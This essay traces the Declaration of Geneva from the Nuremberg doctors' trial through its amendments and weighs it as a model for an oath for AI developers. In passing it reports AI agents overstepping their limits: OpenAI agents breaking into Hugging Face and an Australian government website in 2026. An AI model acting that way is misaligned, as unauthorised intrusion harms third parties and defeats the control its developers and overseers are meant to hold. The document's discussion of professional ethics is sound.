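# The Declaration of Geneva as a model for an AI developers' oath

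## The doctors' pledge of 1948 and the call for an AI developers' oath

The Declaration of Geneva is a pledge of about 150 words for doctors entering their profession. The World Medical Association (WMA), an international federation of national medical associations, adopted it in September 1948, a year after an American court at Nuremberg convicted Nazi doctors of war crimes and crimes against humanity. The drafters started from the Hippocratic Oath, the vow of ancient Greek physicians, and the WMA still labels the pledge "Modern Hippocratic Oath" on its *Declaration of Geneva* page. In recent years, some lawyers, engineers and academics have proposed that people who build artificial intelligence take an oath too, usually citing medicine as the precedent.

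### The Nuremberg doctors' trial

On 9 December 1946 an American military tribunal in Nuremberg opened its case against 23 defendants. According to *The Nuremberg Code*, a critique of the research rules that came out of the trial, 20 were doctors and three were administrators. They were charged with conspiracy, war crimes, crimes against humanity, and membership in a criminal organisation. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *View of the prosecution table at the Medical Case (Doctors') Trial* lists the subjects of the medical experiments behind the charges: high altitude, low temperature, seawater, typhus, jaundice, sulfa drugs, bone grafting and mustard gas. The case also covered forced sterilisation and the so-called Euthanasia Program, in which, according to the museum's *The Doctors Trial*, German doctors planned and carried out the killing of mentally ill and physically impaired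 people whom they deemed "unworthy of life".

After almost 140 days, 85 witnesses and nearly 1,500 documents, the judges gave their verdict on 20 August 1947. They acquitted seven defendants and convicted sixteen, one of them only of belonging to a criminal organisation. Seven of the sixteen were hanged at Landsberg prison on 2 June 1948. Five others received life sentences, and four received terms of ten to twenty years.

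The trial established that doctors are personally responsible for how they use their skills, even when they do what a government wants. The judges also set out ten conditions for experiments on human beings, now known as the Nuremberg Code, the first being the subject's voluntary consent. But the court could try only the people brought before it, and it convicted sixteen people, although almost half of Germany's doctors had joined the Nazi Party.

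### The World Medical Association and its pledge

*The Story of the WMA*, the World Medical Association's own history and the fullest account of its founding, traces the body to wartime meetings in London. Doctors from the allied countries met at the British Medical Association's house to compare notes on practice and training, and in November 1944 some of them began planning a successor to a pre-war international body that had suspended its work. Twenty-nine national organisations became founders at a London conference in September 1946, before the trial had opened, and delegates in Paris adopted the constitution on 18 September 1947, four weeks after the verdict. *The World Medical Association* (1994), a journal article on the body's later troubles, instead places its founding "in the wake of outrage" over the crimes of Hitler's doctors.

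So the federation would probably have existed without the Nuremberg trial. Its declared aims included protecting the profession's honour and interests, and its first assembly spent part of its time discussing how doctors should be paid and who should control medical services. But the trial gave it an urgent subject, and the same assembly also asked why German colleagues had lacked a professional conscience and how to prevent a repetition.

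The pledge has a similarly mixed origin, part of it routine. Medical schools had once made new doctors swear an oath, but the World Medical Association (WMA) believed the custom had lapsed or become a mere formality. It appointed a committee to prepare a "Charter of Medicine" and asked its member associations to send in whatever oaths their countries used. The WMA says the committee studied these for two years. That must count from the 1946 conference, since the WMA was barely a year old when the draft reached its second General Assembly (the full meeting of member associations, which votes on policy). The assembly was due to meet in Prague, but the Czechoslovak association left the WMA and the delegates met in Geneva instead, which gave the pledge its name.

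The pledge was also partly a response to the war. The Geneva assembly received a report on war crimes and medicine, and Charles Hill, the British Medical Association's secretary, said on his return to London that the crimes of Nazi doctors had appalled the profession. A New Zealand newspaper, the Grey River Argus, reported the story in *Doctors' Oath on Crimes Against Humanity* (1948). The article described an amendment to an oath that all doctors had taken for more than 2,500 years, and the only change it mentioned was a promise to take no part in crimes against humanity, whatever the threats. It got the history wrong, since the WMA was acting partly because so many doctors no longer swore any oath, but it correctly identified the new clause.

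The founders valued promises highly. In 1950, the General Assembly met in New York and had to decide whether to admit German doctors. According to Time, the West German doctors' organisation admitted that the profession had betrayed its ethical tradition, and promised never to do so again and to expel members who were personally guilty. Emil Adler, the Israeli delegate, objected that many German doctors had proposed the experiments themselves. The assembly voted 33 to 3 to admit both the Germans and the Japanese.

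### What the 1948 text promises

According to a note on the archived text of the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Geneva* (1948), someone matched it to the versions in other languages in April 1956, so it may differ in places from what the delegates heard. *The Hippocratic Oath II* (Jones, 2006) prints the promise about patients as "the health and life of my patient" and dates the removal of "and life" to 1968. But the archived text has only "health", and so does the quotation in the Association's rules for medical research, the *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964), so the shorter wording is older than 1968.

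Nobody knows who wrote the Hippocratic Oath, which scholars often date to the fourth century BCE. Compared with North's translation, *The Hippocratic Oath* (2002), the promises of 1948 line up like this:

| Promise in 1948 | Nearest line in the Hippocratic Oath | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Devote one's life to the service of humanity | None, though the doctor enters homes "for the benefit of the sick" | New wording for an old idea |
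| Give teachers respect and gratitude | Treat a teacher as a parent, support him in need, teach his sons free | Hippocratic, much reduced |
| Practise with conscience and dignity | Live and practise in purity and by divine law | Hippocratic, without the religion |
| Put the patient's health first | Treat for the patient's benefit, do no harm or injustice | Hippocratic |
| Respect secrets that patients confide | Keep quiet about anything seen or heard that ought to stay private | Hippocratic, narrower |
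| Maintain the profession's honour and traditions | None | The concern of a professional body |
| Treat colleagues as brothers | Treat a teacher's children as siblings | Hippocratic, widened |
| Let no religion, nationality, race, party politics or social standing come between doctor and patient | None in so many words | Answer to Nazi medicine |
| Hold human life in the utmost respect from conception | Give no lethal drug, even on request, and no pessary for abortion | Both |
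| Never use medical knowledge against "the laws of humanity", even under threat | None | Answer to Nazi medicine |
| Promise solemnly, freely and on one's honour | Swear by Apollo and other gods, and accept ruin for breaking the oath | Hippocratic form, without gods or curse |

Jones, writing in a Catholic medical journal, thinks the ban on discrimination is the 1948 text's one clear advance on the Hippocratic Oath, and he ties it to the rejection of Nazi racism. He is less happy with the rest. The Hippocratic Oath forbids particular acts, including seducing patients, while the 1948 text doesn't mention sexual abuse and tends to use phrases such as "utmost respect" instead of outright prohibitions. The promise about human life has two sources, the Hippocratic Oath, which rules out abortion, and the Nuremberg trials, which, as Jones notes, treated forced abortion as a crime against humanity.

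The words "even under threat" are relevant to anyone drafting an oath for employees, because they rule out pressure from someone with power over the doctor as an excuse for doing wrong. Murphy, Coelho and colleagues (2020), in *The WMA and the Foundations of Medical Practice*, argue that the founders expected doctors to refuse what they believed to be wrong even against the state, the courts and their own medical leaders. They may well be right about the founders, but this leaves open who decides what is wrong, and the pledge does not define "the laws of humanity".

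More surprisingly, the drafters left out consent and disability. The Nuremberg judges had put consent first among their conditions for research, but the WMA's pledge a year later did not mention it. The pledge also did not list disability among the grounds on which a doctor must not discriminate, although disabled people were the victims of the Euthanasia Program. (The WMA added it in 1994.) One can argue that "utmost respect for human life" covers the killings, and that the duty to the patient's health covers the experiments. Still, the drafters knew exactly what had gone wrong and had the court record, yet they missed two of its plainest lessons.

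It is also unclear to whom the doctor is making the promise. Jones finds no particular audience in the text, neither a god nor an institution. Ruyter (2018) offers a practical answer in *Declaration of Geneva*: the WMA needed to tell doctors what to comply with and to reassure everyone who might need a doctor.

### Oath, code, licence and company commitment

People who discuss an "oath" for AI often conflate several things that work quite differently. An oath, or pledge, is a personal promise about conduct, made in public. Those who take one usually stake only their conscience and reputation on it. The Declaration of Geneva is such a pledge. It has no penalty clause, and in 1948 the WMA only invited its member associations to recommend it to the medical schools of their countries.

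A code of conduct is longer and consists of rules. The WMA adopted one, the International Code of Medical Ethics, in London in October 1949. Many of its rules would be out of place in an oath recited at a graduation. It barred doctors from advertising themselves except as their national code allowed, taking money beyond a proper fee, and enticing patients away from colleagues. It also required them to observe the Declaration of Geneva, so from 1949 a doctor who had never spoken the pledge could be in breach of it, at least formally.

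A licence is legal permission to practise, which a regulator can withdraw. Licensing tends to develop in stages. The British Medical Association (1980) notes in its ethics guidance that Britain's Medical Act of 1858 set up the General Medical Council so that patients could tell qualified practitioners from unqualified ones. Unqualified people could still treat the sick under the act, but they could be fined £20 for falsely claiming a qualification. This is closer to protecting a title than to full licensing.

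A company commitment is a published promise by a firm about its own conduct. *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers* (Gosier, 2026), an interview with the law professor Chinmayi Sharma, mentions a self-policing agreement that leaders of AI firms signed with the White House in the autumn of 2026. Such an agreement may constrain the firm, but its engineers have made no personal promise, so they have no obligation under it once they move to another employer.

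Many doctors are subject to a pledge, a code and a licence at the same time. When a doctor behaves well, it is hard to tell which of the three, if any, is responsible, so medicine is difficult to use as evidence that oaths work.

### The call for an AI developers' oath

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni drafted an oath for AI practitioners in 2018, before today's AI systems existed. The most developed recent case is Sharma (2025), *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, a law review article which argues that the problem lies mainly with the engineers rather than the technology. Despite its title, it mainly proposes a licence, along with a code and a self-governing profession. Time's essay *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* calls for an actual pledge, arguing that power without conscience is dangerous. At Oxford, a group called OCTAI, in which Christian theologians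 have been the largest contingent, has published a draft in its *Oxford Oath and open letter text*. The draft followed a year of round tables with engineers, philosophers and others, as OCTAI's *Methodology* describes, and industry professionals then helped to revise it. Anyone may propose edits to the version in the *Oxford Oath for AI Practitioners*, which lets the person taking it choose a religious or a secular opening.

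Their reasons overlap. Sharma argues that government lacks the speed and expertise to deal with AI alone, so some of the restraint has to come from the people making the engineering decisions. The need became more urgent in the summer of 2026, when autonomous agents from OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, another technology company. Sharma told Gosier in October that she had not expected "rogue AI" so soon. She also made the best argument for a personal promise rather than another corporate one. A professional ethos gives engineers loyalty to something outside their employer, and professional standards would let them object to an order without having to resign.

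The history of 1948 casts doubt on Sharma's description of professional culture as self-reinforcing. German medicine had as old and proud a culture as any, yet its own representatives told the WMA in 1950 that the profession had violated that tradition. Time noted that the organised doctors had not even protested while Hitler was in power. A defender of oaths can reply that this failure is why the WMA wrote "even under threat" into the new pledge. The drafting history cannot show whether those words have ever stopped anyone.

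The timing also differs. The WMA wrote its pledge after the crimes, the trial and the hangings, when hardly anyone in medicine disputed that something terrible had happened. AI developers have had incidents and alarms but nothing comparable to the Nuremberg trial, and most of what their oath would guard against lies in the future. They would have less agreement about what the wrongs are. Even with broader agreement, the doctors left out consent and have changed their text six times. Can a pledge with that history, voluntary from the start, serve as a template for the people who build the most capable AI systems?

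## How the Declaration of Geneva was amended from 1948 to 2017

The archived versions of the Declaration show that only the closing line of 1948, in which doctors promise "solemnly, freely and upon my honour", has kept its wording, apart from spelling and a comma. This makes it hard to accept the World Medical Association's account on its page about the text, which refers to "very few and careful revisions" and calls the document "relatively uninfluenced by zeitgeist and modernism".

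The table lists the clauses that changed before 2017 and their current status. The 1968 row is based on the French text in the World Medical Association's *Code International d'Ethique Médicale* (1968), and the other rows are based on English copies.

| Version | Who changed it | Patients' secrets | Respect for human life | Use of medical knowledge | Forbidden grounds of discrimination | Colleagues |
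|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | General Assembly, Geneva (original text) | Respect them | "from the time of conception" | Not "contrary to the laws of humanity", even under threat | Five | "my brothers" |
| 1968 | Assembly, Sydney | Respect them even after the patient's death | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 1983 | Assembly, Venice | Unchanged | "from its beginning even under threat" | Not "contrary to the laws of humanity" | Unchanged | Unchanged |
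| 1994 | Assembly, Stockholm | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Eleven | "my sisters and brothers" |
| 2005 | Council, Divonne-les-Bains | Unchanged | No starting point, no mention of threat | Not "contrary to the laws of humanity, even under threat" | Eleven, plus "any other factor" | Unchanged |
| 2006 | Council, Divonne-les-Bains | Unchanged | Unchanged | Not "to violate human rights and civil liberties, even under threat" | Unchanged | Unchanged |
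| 2017 | Assembly, Chicago | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Respect and gratitude for "teachers, colleagues, and students" |

The WMA's member associations voted on the changes of 1968, 1983, 1994 and 2017, which the WMA calls amendments. Its Council, a much smaller governing body, made the 2005 and 2006 changes on its own, and the WMA calls those editorial revisions.

### Secrecy after death

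In Sydney in August 1968, WMA members extended the duty of secrecy beyond the patient's death and made the same addition to the International Code of Medical Ethics, the WMA's longer set of rules. Jones links the change to a modern concern with privacy as a right, and finds nothing like it in the Hippocratic tradition. The delegates also adopted a policy on how doctors should determine death; its current version is the World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Sydney on the Determination of Death* (2016). One discussion may have led to the other, but this is a guess.

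The pledge has never allowed an exception to secrecy, but the 2006 edition of the World Medical Association's *International Code of Medical Ethics* permits disclosure if the patient consents, or if disclosure is the only way to remove a real and imminent threat of harm. The pledge, read literally, therefore forbids a doctor to warn a patient's intended victim, even when the code would permit it.

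Jones also says that the promise about the patient's health lost the words "and life" in 1968, but the shorter wording is older. He was probably working from a different printing, because he also says the Sydney assembly added "the" to "by all means in my power", and the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Geneva 1948* already has "the" there. It's also possible that the English text delegates heard in Geneva included "and life", and that someone removed the phrase in 1956 while matching the text to the other languages. The first change to the pledge would then have happened without a vote.

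### From "conception" to "its beginning"

The promise about human life caused the most trouble from the start. The encyclopedia entry *International Code of Medical Ethics* reports that the 1949 draft of that longer code allowed therapeutic abortion only where the doctor's conscience and national law permitted it. The WMA deleted that sentence and a reference to conception. A year after pledging to respect life "from the time of conception", doctors adopted a code that mentioned only "preserving human life".

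In Venice in October 1983, the members brought the pledge closer to the code. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Geneva 1983* replaces "from the time of conception" with "from its beginning", and the French text, *Serment de Genève* (1983), makes the same change. Jones sees "the shadow of abortion" here. Many countries had liberalised their abortion laws in the 1960s and 1970s, and the new wording let a doctor who performed early abortions take the pledge, provided she believed that a human life had not yet begun. Jones concedes that a doctor who dates life from fertilisation could take it too. The compromise let both sides say the same words and mean different things by them. Jones infers the motive from the text, but it is hard to think of another.

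The Spanish copy complicates the dating. The World Medical Association's *Declaración de Ginebra de la Asociación Médica Mundial* (1968) already has "desde su comienzo", from its beginning, fifteen years before Venice, while the French copy of 1968 still has "dès la conception". The Spanish sheet carries the same letterhead as a WMA document of 1994, so somebody probably retyped it later and may have updated the phrase. Or Spanish-speaking doctors may have been making a different promise all along. The same sheet renders "the laws of humanity" as "las leyes humanas", or "human laws", which a reader could take to mean the laws of the state. On that reading, a doctor who carried out a brutal law would be keeping the promise, which almost reverses the clause's meaning. An oath for AI developers, who work in many languages, would face the same risk, so its drafters should check the translations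 of the contested phrases first.

The Venice assembly made another change, which has had less attention. In 1948 the words "even under threat" belonged to the promise about medical knowledge, but in 1983 they moved to the promise about human life. Jones does not discuss this move. He criticises a new "and" that separated respect for life from the laws of humanity, and so made it easier to deny that abortion could offend against both. Moving the words about threat seems at least as serious. The promise about medical knowledge was still unconditional on its face, but for 22 years it no longer expressly ruled out coercion as an excuse, which was one of the things the founders had most wanted to rule out.

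### The longer list of 1994

In Stockholm in September 1994, the World Medical Association's members reworded two of the five grounds on which the 1948 text forbade discrimination, changing "religion" to "creed" and "party politics" to "political affiliation". They also added age, disease, disability, ethnic origin, gender and sexual orientation. The *Declaration of Geneva 1994* calls colleagues "sisters and brothers" instead of "brothers".

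Jones attributes the amendment to an "agenda of inclusion" and is wary of some of the political movements behind it. He still accepts it as a valid extension of the original because, he argues, a promise to treat people equally doesn't commit a doctor to agreeing with how they see themselves. Since even a critic this conservative accepts the amendment, it probably rested on fairly wide agreement.

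The Declaration's list of factors that must not affect a doctor's duty to a patient did not include disability until 1994, 46 years after the Declaration was adopted. Such a list can seem to permit discrimination on any ground it omits. A general phrase at the end addresses this problem, and the Council added one in 2005.

### The 2004 rule and the Council's edits

For a long time, even minor changes to World Medical Association (WMA) policies went to the full membership. According to the heading of the WMA's *Regulations in Time of Armed Conflict* (1983), an assembly adopted those rules in Havana in 1956 and the next one, in Istanbul, "edited" them. By 2004 the WMA had so many statements and declarations that updating them this way had become a burden, so the General Assembly in Tokyo let the Council approve minor changes to existing policies by itself. As Jones quotes the rule, the Council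 could make "editorial corrections" and remove outdated references, but it could not change a policy's substance.

In May 2005 the Council, which by Jones's count had sixteen voting members, met in the French town of Divonne-les-Bains and approved "minor revisions" to twelve documents, including the pledge. Most of the edits in the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Geneva 2005* are trivial, such as changing "which" to "that". But the Council also deleted "from its beginning", the pledge's last allusion to the unborn.

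Jones objected in the *Catholic Medical Quarterly* a few months later. He believes that human life deserves protection from conception, and he argued that the deletion removed the last trace of a central part of Hippocratic ethics. He also objected to the procedure, on grounds that do not depend on any view of abortion. A small committee with authority over minor revisions had changed the content of one of the WMA's founding documents. The *World Medical Journal* published a notice in June 2005, but there was no press release, and the assembly that October seems not to have noticed the change. Jones wanted an open debate and a vote of the whole membership.

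If the WMA ever published its reasons for the deletion, they are hard to find. The archived text records only that the Council "editorially revised" it. The best available defence comes from Jones himself, who admits that respect for human life implicitly covers all of a life, from whenever it begins. The deleted words were therefore logically redundant.

One way to test whether an amendment changed the pledge's substance is to ask whether a doctor could keep one version and break the other. By this test, the deletion changed almost nothing, since a doctor who dates life from conception has the same duties before and after it, as does a doctor who dates life from birth. The phrase "or any other factor", added in May 2005, forbids conduct that the old list did not cover, such as neglecting a patient for being rude or for having caused the accident that injured both doctor and patient. Jones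 thinks this phrase generalises the clause "without changing it", but by this test it is a bigger change than the deletion.

The test is not enough, though, because the Declaration of Geneva has no penalties and its value lies mostly in what doctors publicly affirm. In 2005 they stopped affirming something that their associations had chosen by vote in 1983. Wording that settled a dispute among the members is not an editorial matter, even if it adds nothing logically, so Jones was right about the procedure.

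His article appeared in February 2006, three months before the Council revised the text again. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Geneva 2006* replaces "contrary to the laws of humanity" with "to violate human rights and civil liberties". Both approaches give the same answer here. Suppose a doctor signs a needless quarantine order to keep an opposition candidate at home for the last week of a campaign. That violates the candidate's civil liberties, but few people would call it a breach of the laws of humanity, a phrase that recalls the charges at Nuremberg. The doctor would therefore break only the 2006 promise. The new wording may also be weaker in one respect, because civil liberties vary with national law, and the laws of humanity were supposed to stand above it.

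The rule of 2004, as Jones quotes it, mentioned deleting outdated references. The Council went further by replacing "laws of humanity", which a defender could call outdated, with a new standard, human rights. It may well be a better standard, even if the Council was the wrong body to introduce it. Nobody had ever defined the laws of humanity, while treaties and constitutions spell out human rights at length. Students at Imperial College London had already put the language of human rights into their own version of the pledge in 2001.

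The French text of that year, the World Medical Association's *Déclaration de Genève* (2006), has a footnote saying that the secretariat corrected typing errors in the discrimination clause on 27 June 2014. Those corrections, by contrast, were an editorial revision in the ordinary sense. The General Assembly kept both disputed changes when it adopted a new text in 2017, so the members did eventually approve them, more than a decade late.

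### The revision of 2016 and 2017

*The Revised Declaration of Geneva* (Parsa-Parsi, 2017) gives the fullest account of the last revision. Ramin Parsa-Parsi of the German Medical Association, who led it, explains that the WMA circulates its policies for review every ten years. The pledge came up in 2016, a decade after the Council's last edit. The WMA set up an international workgroup to review the pledge's content, structure, audience and use, and to decide whether it needed amending at all. The German association chaired the group, though the pledge had been written after the crimes of an earlier generation of German doctors, and the WMA had argued in 1950 over whether to admit German doctors.

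The workgroup allowed nearly two years for the revision. It surveyed the member associations and asked them for comments several times, the last time in July and August 2017. In May and June of that year, it also posted a draft on the WMA's website for three weeks and sent it to outside experts. It then revised the draft, and the General Assembly adopted the result in Chicago on 14 October 2017.

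Parsa-Parsi writes that the group reviewed every comment carefully, but he doesn't say how many there were or give an example of one that was rejected, so an outsider can't tell how much the consultation changed. Tidsskriftet (2017), the Norwegian medical association's journal, reported that 50 national associations attended the vote in Chicago, where they also passed more than 30 other items. BioEdge's *World Medical Association to revise 'Hippocratic Oath'*, a news report from the start of the review, put the membership at 112, so fewer than half of the associations were present. *World Medical Association Revamps Modern-Day Hippocratic Oath*, in the trade magazine Associations Now (2017), said the WMA had made the change "quietly". The process was still far more open than anything the Council did in 2005. The WMA later spent four years on its longer code, which the members adopted unanimously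 in 2022. *Toward a Global Bioethics* quotes the drafters of that code calling it "an ethical document, adopted in a political procedure", a description that also suits the pledge.

The largest addition to the World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Geneva* (2017) is a promise to respect "the autonomy and dignity of my patient". The workgroup revising the pledge had compared it with the WMA's other ethical documents and found that this was the most notable gap. The workgroup also moved the promises about patients to the top, ahead of those about the profession. The patient's "health" became "health and well-being", and doctors now promise to follow "good medical practice", which ties the pledge to standards that others write and update.

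The opening words also changed. Earlier versions began "At the time of being admitted as a member of the medical profession", which suits a graduation. The current version begins "As a member of the medical profession", which an experienced doctor can say as naturally as a student. Parsa-Parsi doesn't discuss this edit, but it matters for any oath whose first takers would already be in mid-career.

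BioEdge had listed some of the disputes of the previous seventy years, including abortion, euthanasia, genetic engineering and conscientious objection, and remarked that the workgroup "has its work cut out". The 2017 text mentions none of these disputes. It also includes both respect for autonomy and respect for human life without ranking them, so supporters and opponents of assisted dying can each cite a line that supports their position.

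Parsa-Parsi, who chaired the workgroup, describes the clause on autonomy, the clause on doctors' health and the reordering of the whole document, and ends by referring to "these and other editorial amendments". If "editorial" can cover all of these changes, the word is too vague to define the limit of anyone's powers.

### The campaign for the doctor's own health

In one new clause, doctors promise to look after their own health, well-being and abilities so that they can give "care of the highest standard". Medrecruit's *The history of the Declaration of Geneva* (2023) credits the clause to Sam Hazledine, a doctor who had watched disillusioned classmates leave medicine. He collected 4,500 doctors' signatures and took the petition to the workgroup. The workgroup and the assembly in Chicago both backed the clause unanimously.

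This account of Hazledine's success comes from Medrecruit, the recruitment company for doctors that he founded. Parsa-Parsi mentions neither Hazledine nor the petition. He traces the clause to the survey of member associations and to a statement on physicians' well-being that the WMA adopted in October 2015, before the workgroup existed. The two accounts are compatible, since the WMA already cared about the subject when Hazledine brought a drafted sentence and a petition while the text was being revised. But it is impossible to say whether the clause would have been added without him.

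The campaign was small, whatever it contributed. The WMA now represents over ten million doctors, and 4,500 signatures is fewer than one for every two thousand of them. The request also had no natural opponents, since it asked doctors to look after themselves on the grounds that this would benefit patients. A petition on abortion would have been much less likely to succeed, however many people had signed it.

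### Why the wording changed

The WMA has explained its reasons in detail only for the 2017 amendments. The reasons for earlier changes must be inferred from the wording and its context, so parts of this classification are less certain than others.

| Cause | Changes | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in norms | Secrecy after death (1968), six new grounds of discrimination (1994), human rights (2006), autonomy (2017) | The WMA's own explanation for autonomy, inference for the others |
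| Compromise over a disputed question | "From its beginning" (1983) and its deletion (2005) | Jones's reading, and the cuts to the draft code of 1949 |
| Lobbying | The doctor's own health (2017) | Medrecruit's account, though Parsa-Parsi credits the WMA's members and policy |
| Tone | "Dedicate" for "consecrate", and the end of "sisters and brothers" (both 2017) | Parsa-Parsi calls the line about siblings outdated, and the other change speaks for itself |

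To compromise over abortion, the members or the Council made the wording vaguer at each step. The pledge first required respect for human life from conception, then from an unspecified beginning, and finally without mentioning a beginning. This allowed doctors with opposed convictions to take the same pledge, but left it with less content. The norms had the opposite effect, making the text longer and more specific.

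None of these causes explains two additions made in 2017, which repaired omissions from 1948. The Hippocratic Oath obliged doctors to teach, and Jones had complained in 2006 that the Declaration of Geneva left this out. The workgroup added a promise to share medical knowledge, which Parsa-Parsi says was meant to express the duty to teach the next generation. The clause mentions only patients and "the advancement of healthcare", so a doctor could satisfy it by publishing research without training anyone. The workgroup also thought the ancient oath had called for mutual respect between teachers and students, whereas the WMA's pledge had required it only of students, so it added respect for students. The same edit removed the phrase "sisters and brothers", which had been in the pledge for 23 years.

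### Seventy years from consent to autonomy

In August 1947, the judges at Nuremberg made voluntary consent the first condition of research on human beings. The WMA didn't add the word "autonomy" to the Declaration of Geneva until October 2017, and the declaration still doesn't contain the word "consent".

The pledge was the last of the WMA's main ethical texts to include self-determination. Informed consent was central to the WMA's 1964 rules for medical research, as *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* notes, and its 2006 code recognised the patient's right to accept or refuse treatment. When the WMA announced its review of the pledge, it said one reason was that self-determination had become one of the most important principles of medical ethics but the pledge did not mention it.

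In 1995 the British Medical Association's annual meeting asked for an updated Hippocratic Oath. A working party wrote one that emphasized patients' choices and their need for information, and included a promise not to give treatment that "an informed and competent patient refuses". It was almost three times as long as the Declaration of Geneva, and the British planned to offer it to the WMA in 1998 as an alternative to the Declaration, or even a replacement. According to Jones, the WMA showed no interest. He was glad, because he found the draft wordy and parochial and objected strongly to its line accepting abortion "within an ethical and legal framework". The promise about refusing treatment might have won support by itself, but the British had combined it with a statement on abortion, the one subject on which the WMA had spent decades making its wording vaguer.

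The clause on doctors' health went from a WMA policy statement into the pledge in only two years, though it was hardly more urgent than consent. As far as two cases can show, it was added faster because the WMA issued the statement just before a scheduled review, whereas no review was scheduled when consent became a recognised principle.

### Separate documents for later abuses

The WMA wrote the pledge in response to atrocities, but it mostly responded to later abuses by writing new documents rather than changing the pledge. It adopted rules for armed conflict in 1956, rules for research in 1964, and the Declaration of Tokyo, on torture, in October 1975. The Declaration of Tokyo bars doctors from taking part in or condoning torture or other cruel treatment of prisoners, and from force-feeding a prisoner who refuses food and is capable of a rational decision. It describes torture as "contrary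 to the laws of humanity", a phrase the Council later removed from the pledge. When the members next amended the pledge, in 1983, they added nothing about torture.

A 150-word pledge is short enough for a graduate to recite, and a separate policy on hunger strikes can include the detail that a prison doctor needs. The WMA itself advises against reading the pledge on its own. However, most doctors never recite the detailed rules, and a doctor may well take the pledge without knowing that the Declaration of Tokyo exists.

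Outsiders have also argued over whether to supplement the Declaration or rewrite it. A group of health professionals proposed a "Planetary Health Pledge" that covered climate and the environment and borrowed heavily from the WMA's text. *Climate change and the different roles of physicians* (2021) criticises the proposal for going beyond a supplement. Nine of the proposed pledge's thirteen paragraphs dealt with topics already in the Declaration, and the critics said these changed the original's ethics without explaining why. The critics were open to adding environmental duties to the Declaration, which covers little beyond the doctor-patient relationship, but thought rewriting its core was dangerous.

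The World Medical Association continues to write separate documents. At its assembly in Rotterdam in October 2026, it adopted a declaration on protecting medical neutrality in armed conflict and a statement on false health information.

The WMA's list of new policies from that meeting, as it stood in November 2026, did not show a change to the pledge, and there was no public sign of a new review. The ten-year cycle would bring one in about 2027, but a review may not change the wording. The WMA's declaration on determining death, which the members last amended in October 2016, came up on the same cycle, and the Council reaffirmed it in April 2026. If the WMA does reopen the pledge, it will have at least one proposal to consider. *Call for amendment of Declaration of Geneva of the World Medical Association* (2024) points out that no health system can meet every need, and that doctors in poor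 settings often have to decide alone who gets scarce treatment. The pledge requires them to put "my patient" first and, since 2005, to let no "other factor" intervene, which gives little help to a doctor who must choose which of two patients gets the only bed.

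## Who would take an AI developers' oath, and how their position differs from a doctor's

The Declaration of Geneva is a doctor's promise, and it protects that doctor's patients. An AI developers' oath has no obvious speaker or beneficiary, so its drafters must first decide who takes it and to whom those people owe a duty.

### The choice of oath-takers

Existing proposals differ on who should take the oath. The Oxford group wrote its draft for people with little power. *Why does the world need an AI Oath?* (Drake, 2026) explains that most people who work in AI lead neither a company nor a government, but still face moral decisions in their daily work. Sharma would include every engineer who builds AI products for the market. By contrast, after an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wanted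 the company prosecuted and its officers held accountable, according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026).

The groups differ in what they can decide and what they can refuse.

| Who swears | What they can decide | What they can refuse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers at frontier companies | Which methods to pursue and how to run experiments | Work on a dangerous capability | They rarely control a model's release, and a colleague can take over |
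| All technical staff at those companies | Details of data, training, security and testing | Their own share of a task, or a whole project if enough of them refuse together | Each sees only part of the system |
| Executives | Budgets, deadlines, release, and whom to tell after an accident | Demands from investors or a government | They have the most to lose by falling behind a competitor |
| Every AI engineer | Mostly how to build products on other companies' models | A harmful application | The group has no clear edge and little influence over frontier models |

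An oath for every AI engineer suits Sharma's purposes, since she also worries about hiring software and facial recognition. For the most capable models, though, it would mostly bind people who have no say in how those models are built. The realistic candidates there are technical staff and executives, and probably both should swear. The words "even under threat" in the doctors' pledge apply more naturally to people who receive orders than to executives, who mostly give them. But if only the staff swore, the whole burden would fall on the people with the least authority, and those who set the deadlines would have promised nothing. Some executives would no doubt swear for the publicity, but their employees could still quote the promise back to them.

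Nobody needs to settle this quickly. In June 2026 the Oxford group was collecting signatures for an open letter. It had put off forming a fellowship of oath-takers because, Drake says, an oath should last a very long time.

### The people the oath would protect

A patient is a particular person who can complain, change doctors or sue. An AI system's users are a poor equivalent, because many of the people it harms may never use it. An OpenAI product harmed the Australian agency, which didn't need to be a user for that to happen. Valerie Pasquarella, an environmental scientist interviewed in *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?* (D'Agostino, 2022), supports oaths partly because AI researchers may never meet the people their work affects most.

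The Declaration of Geneva opens with the service of humanity, but most of its promises concern the patient, so it is clear whom they are meant to protect. An AI developers' oath that replaced the patient with "humanity" would leave open who represents humanity, a question D'Agostino raises about consulting those affected by AI.

Accountants may be a closer parallel to AI developers than doctors are. A company pays its auditor, but investors who have never met the auditor rely on the accounts. Sharma made the comparison in a 2024 interview with Fordham, saying that nobody wants Enron's accountants to care only about Enron. American courts once refused to let outsiders sue professionals for financial losses, fearing a flood of claims. They later allowed many such suits, and one federal court suggested in 1968 that the threat of being sued would make accountants more careful. On this model,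 AI developers would owe a duty to anyone their system could foreseeably harm, including people who aren't customers. That is still a large group with conflicting interests, but a developer can at least ask who is in it before starting a risky test.

### Mittelstadt's argument against the medical model

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) makes a systematic case against borrowing from medicine. It considers at least 84 public and private statements on AI ethics, whose principles had converged on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt thought this resemblance gave the principles more credibility than they deserved. He was writing about principles rather than oaths, but he counts the Declaration of Geneva among the standards that make medicine different, so his argument also applies to an AI developers' oath modelled on it.

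Mittelstadt first compares the aims of the two professions. Doctors broadly share the aim of protecting the patient's health, and they have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to put the patient's interests first. He grants that hospitals also have to cover their costs, but says that strict regulation keeps money from overriding the patient's welfare. AI companies and their employees answer mainly to shareholders. Because they have no patient whose interests come first, he argues, ethical decisions become competitive rather than cooperative.

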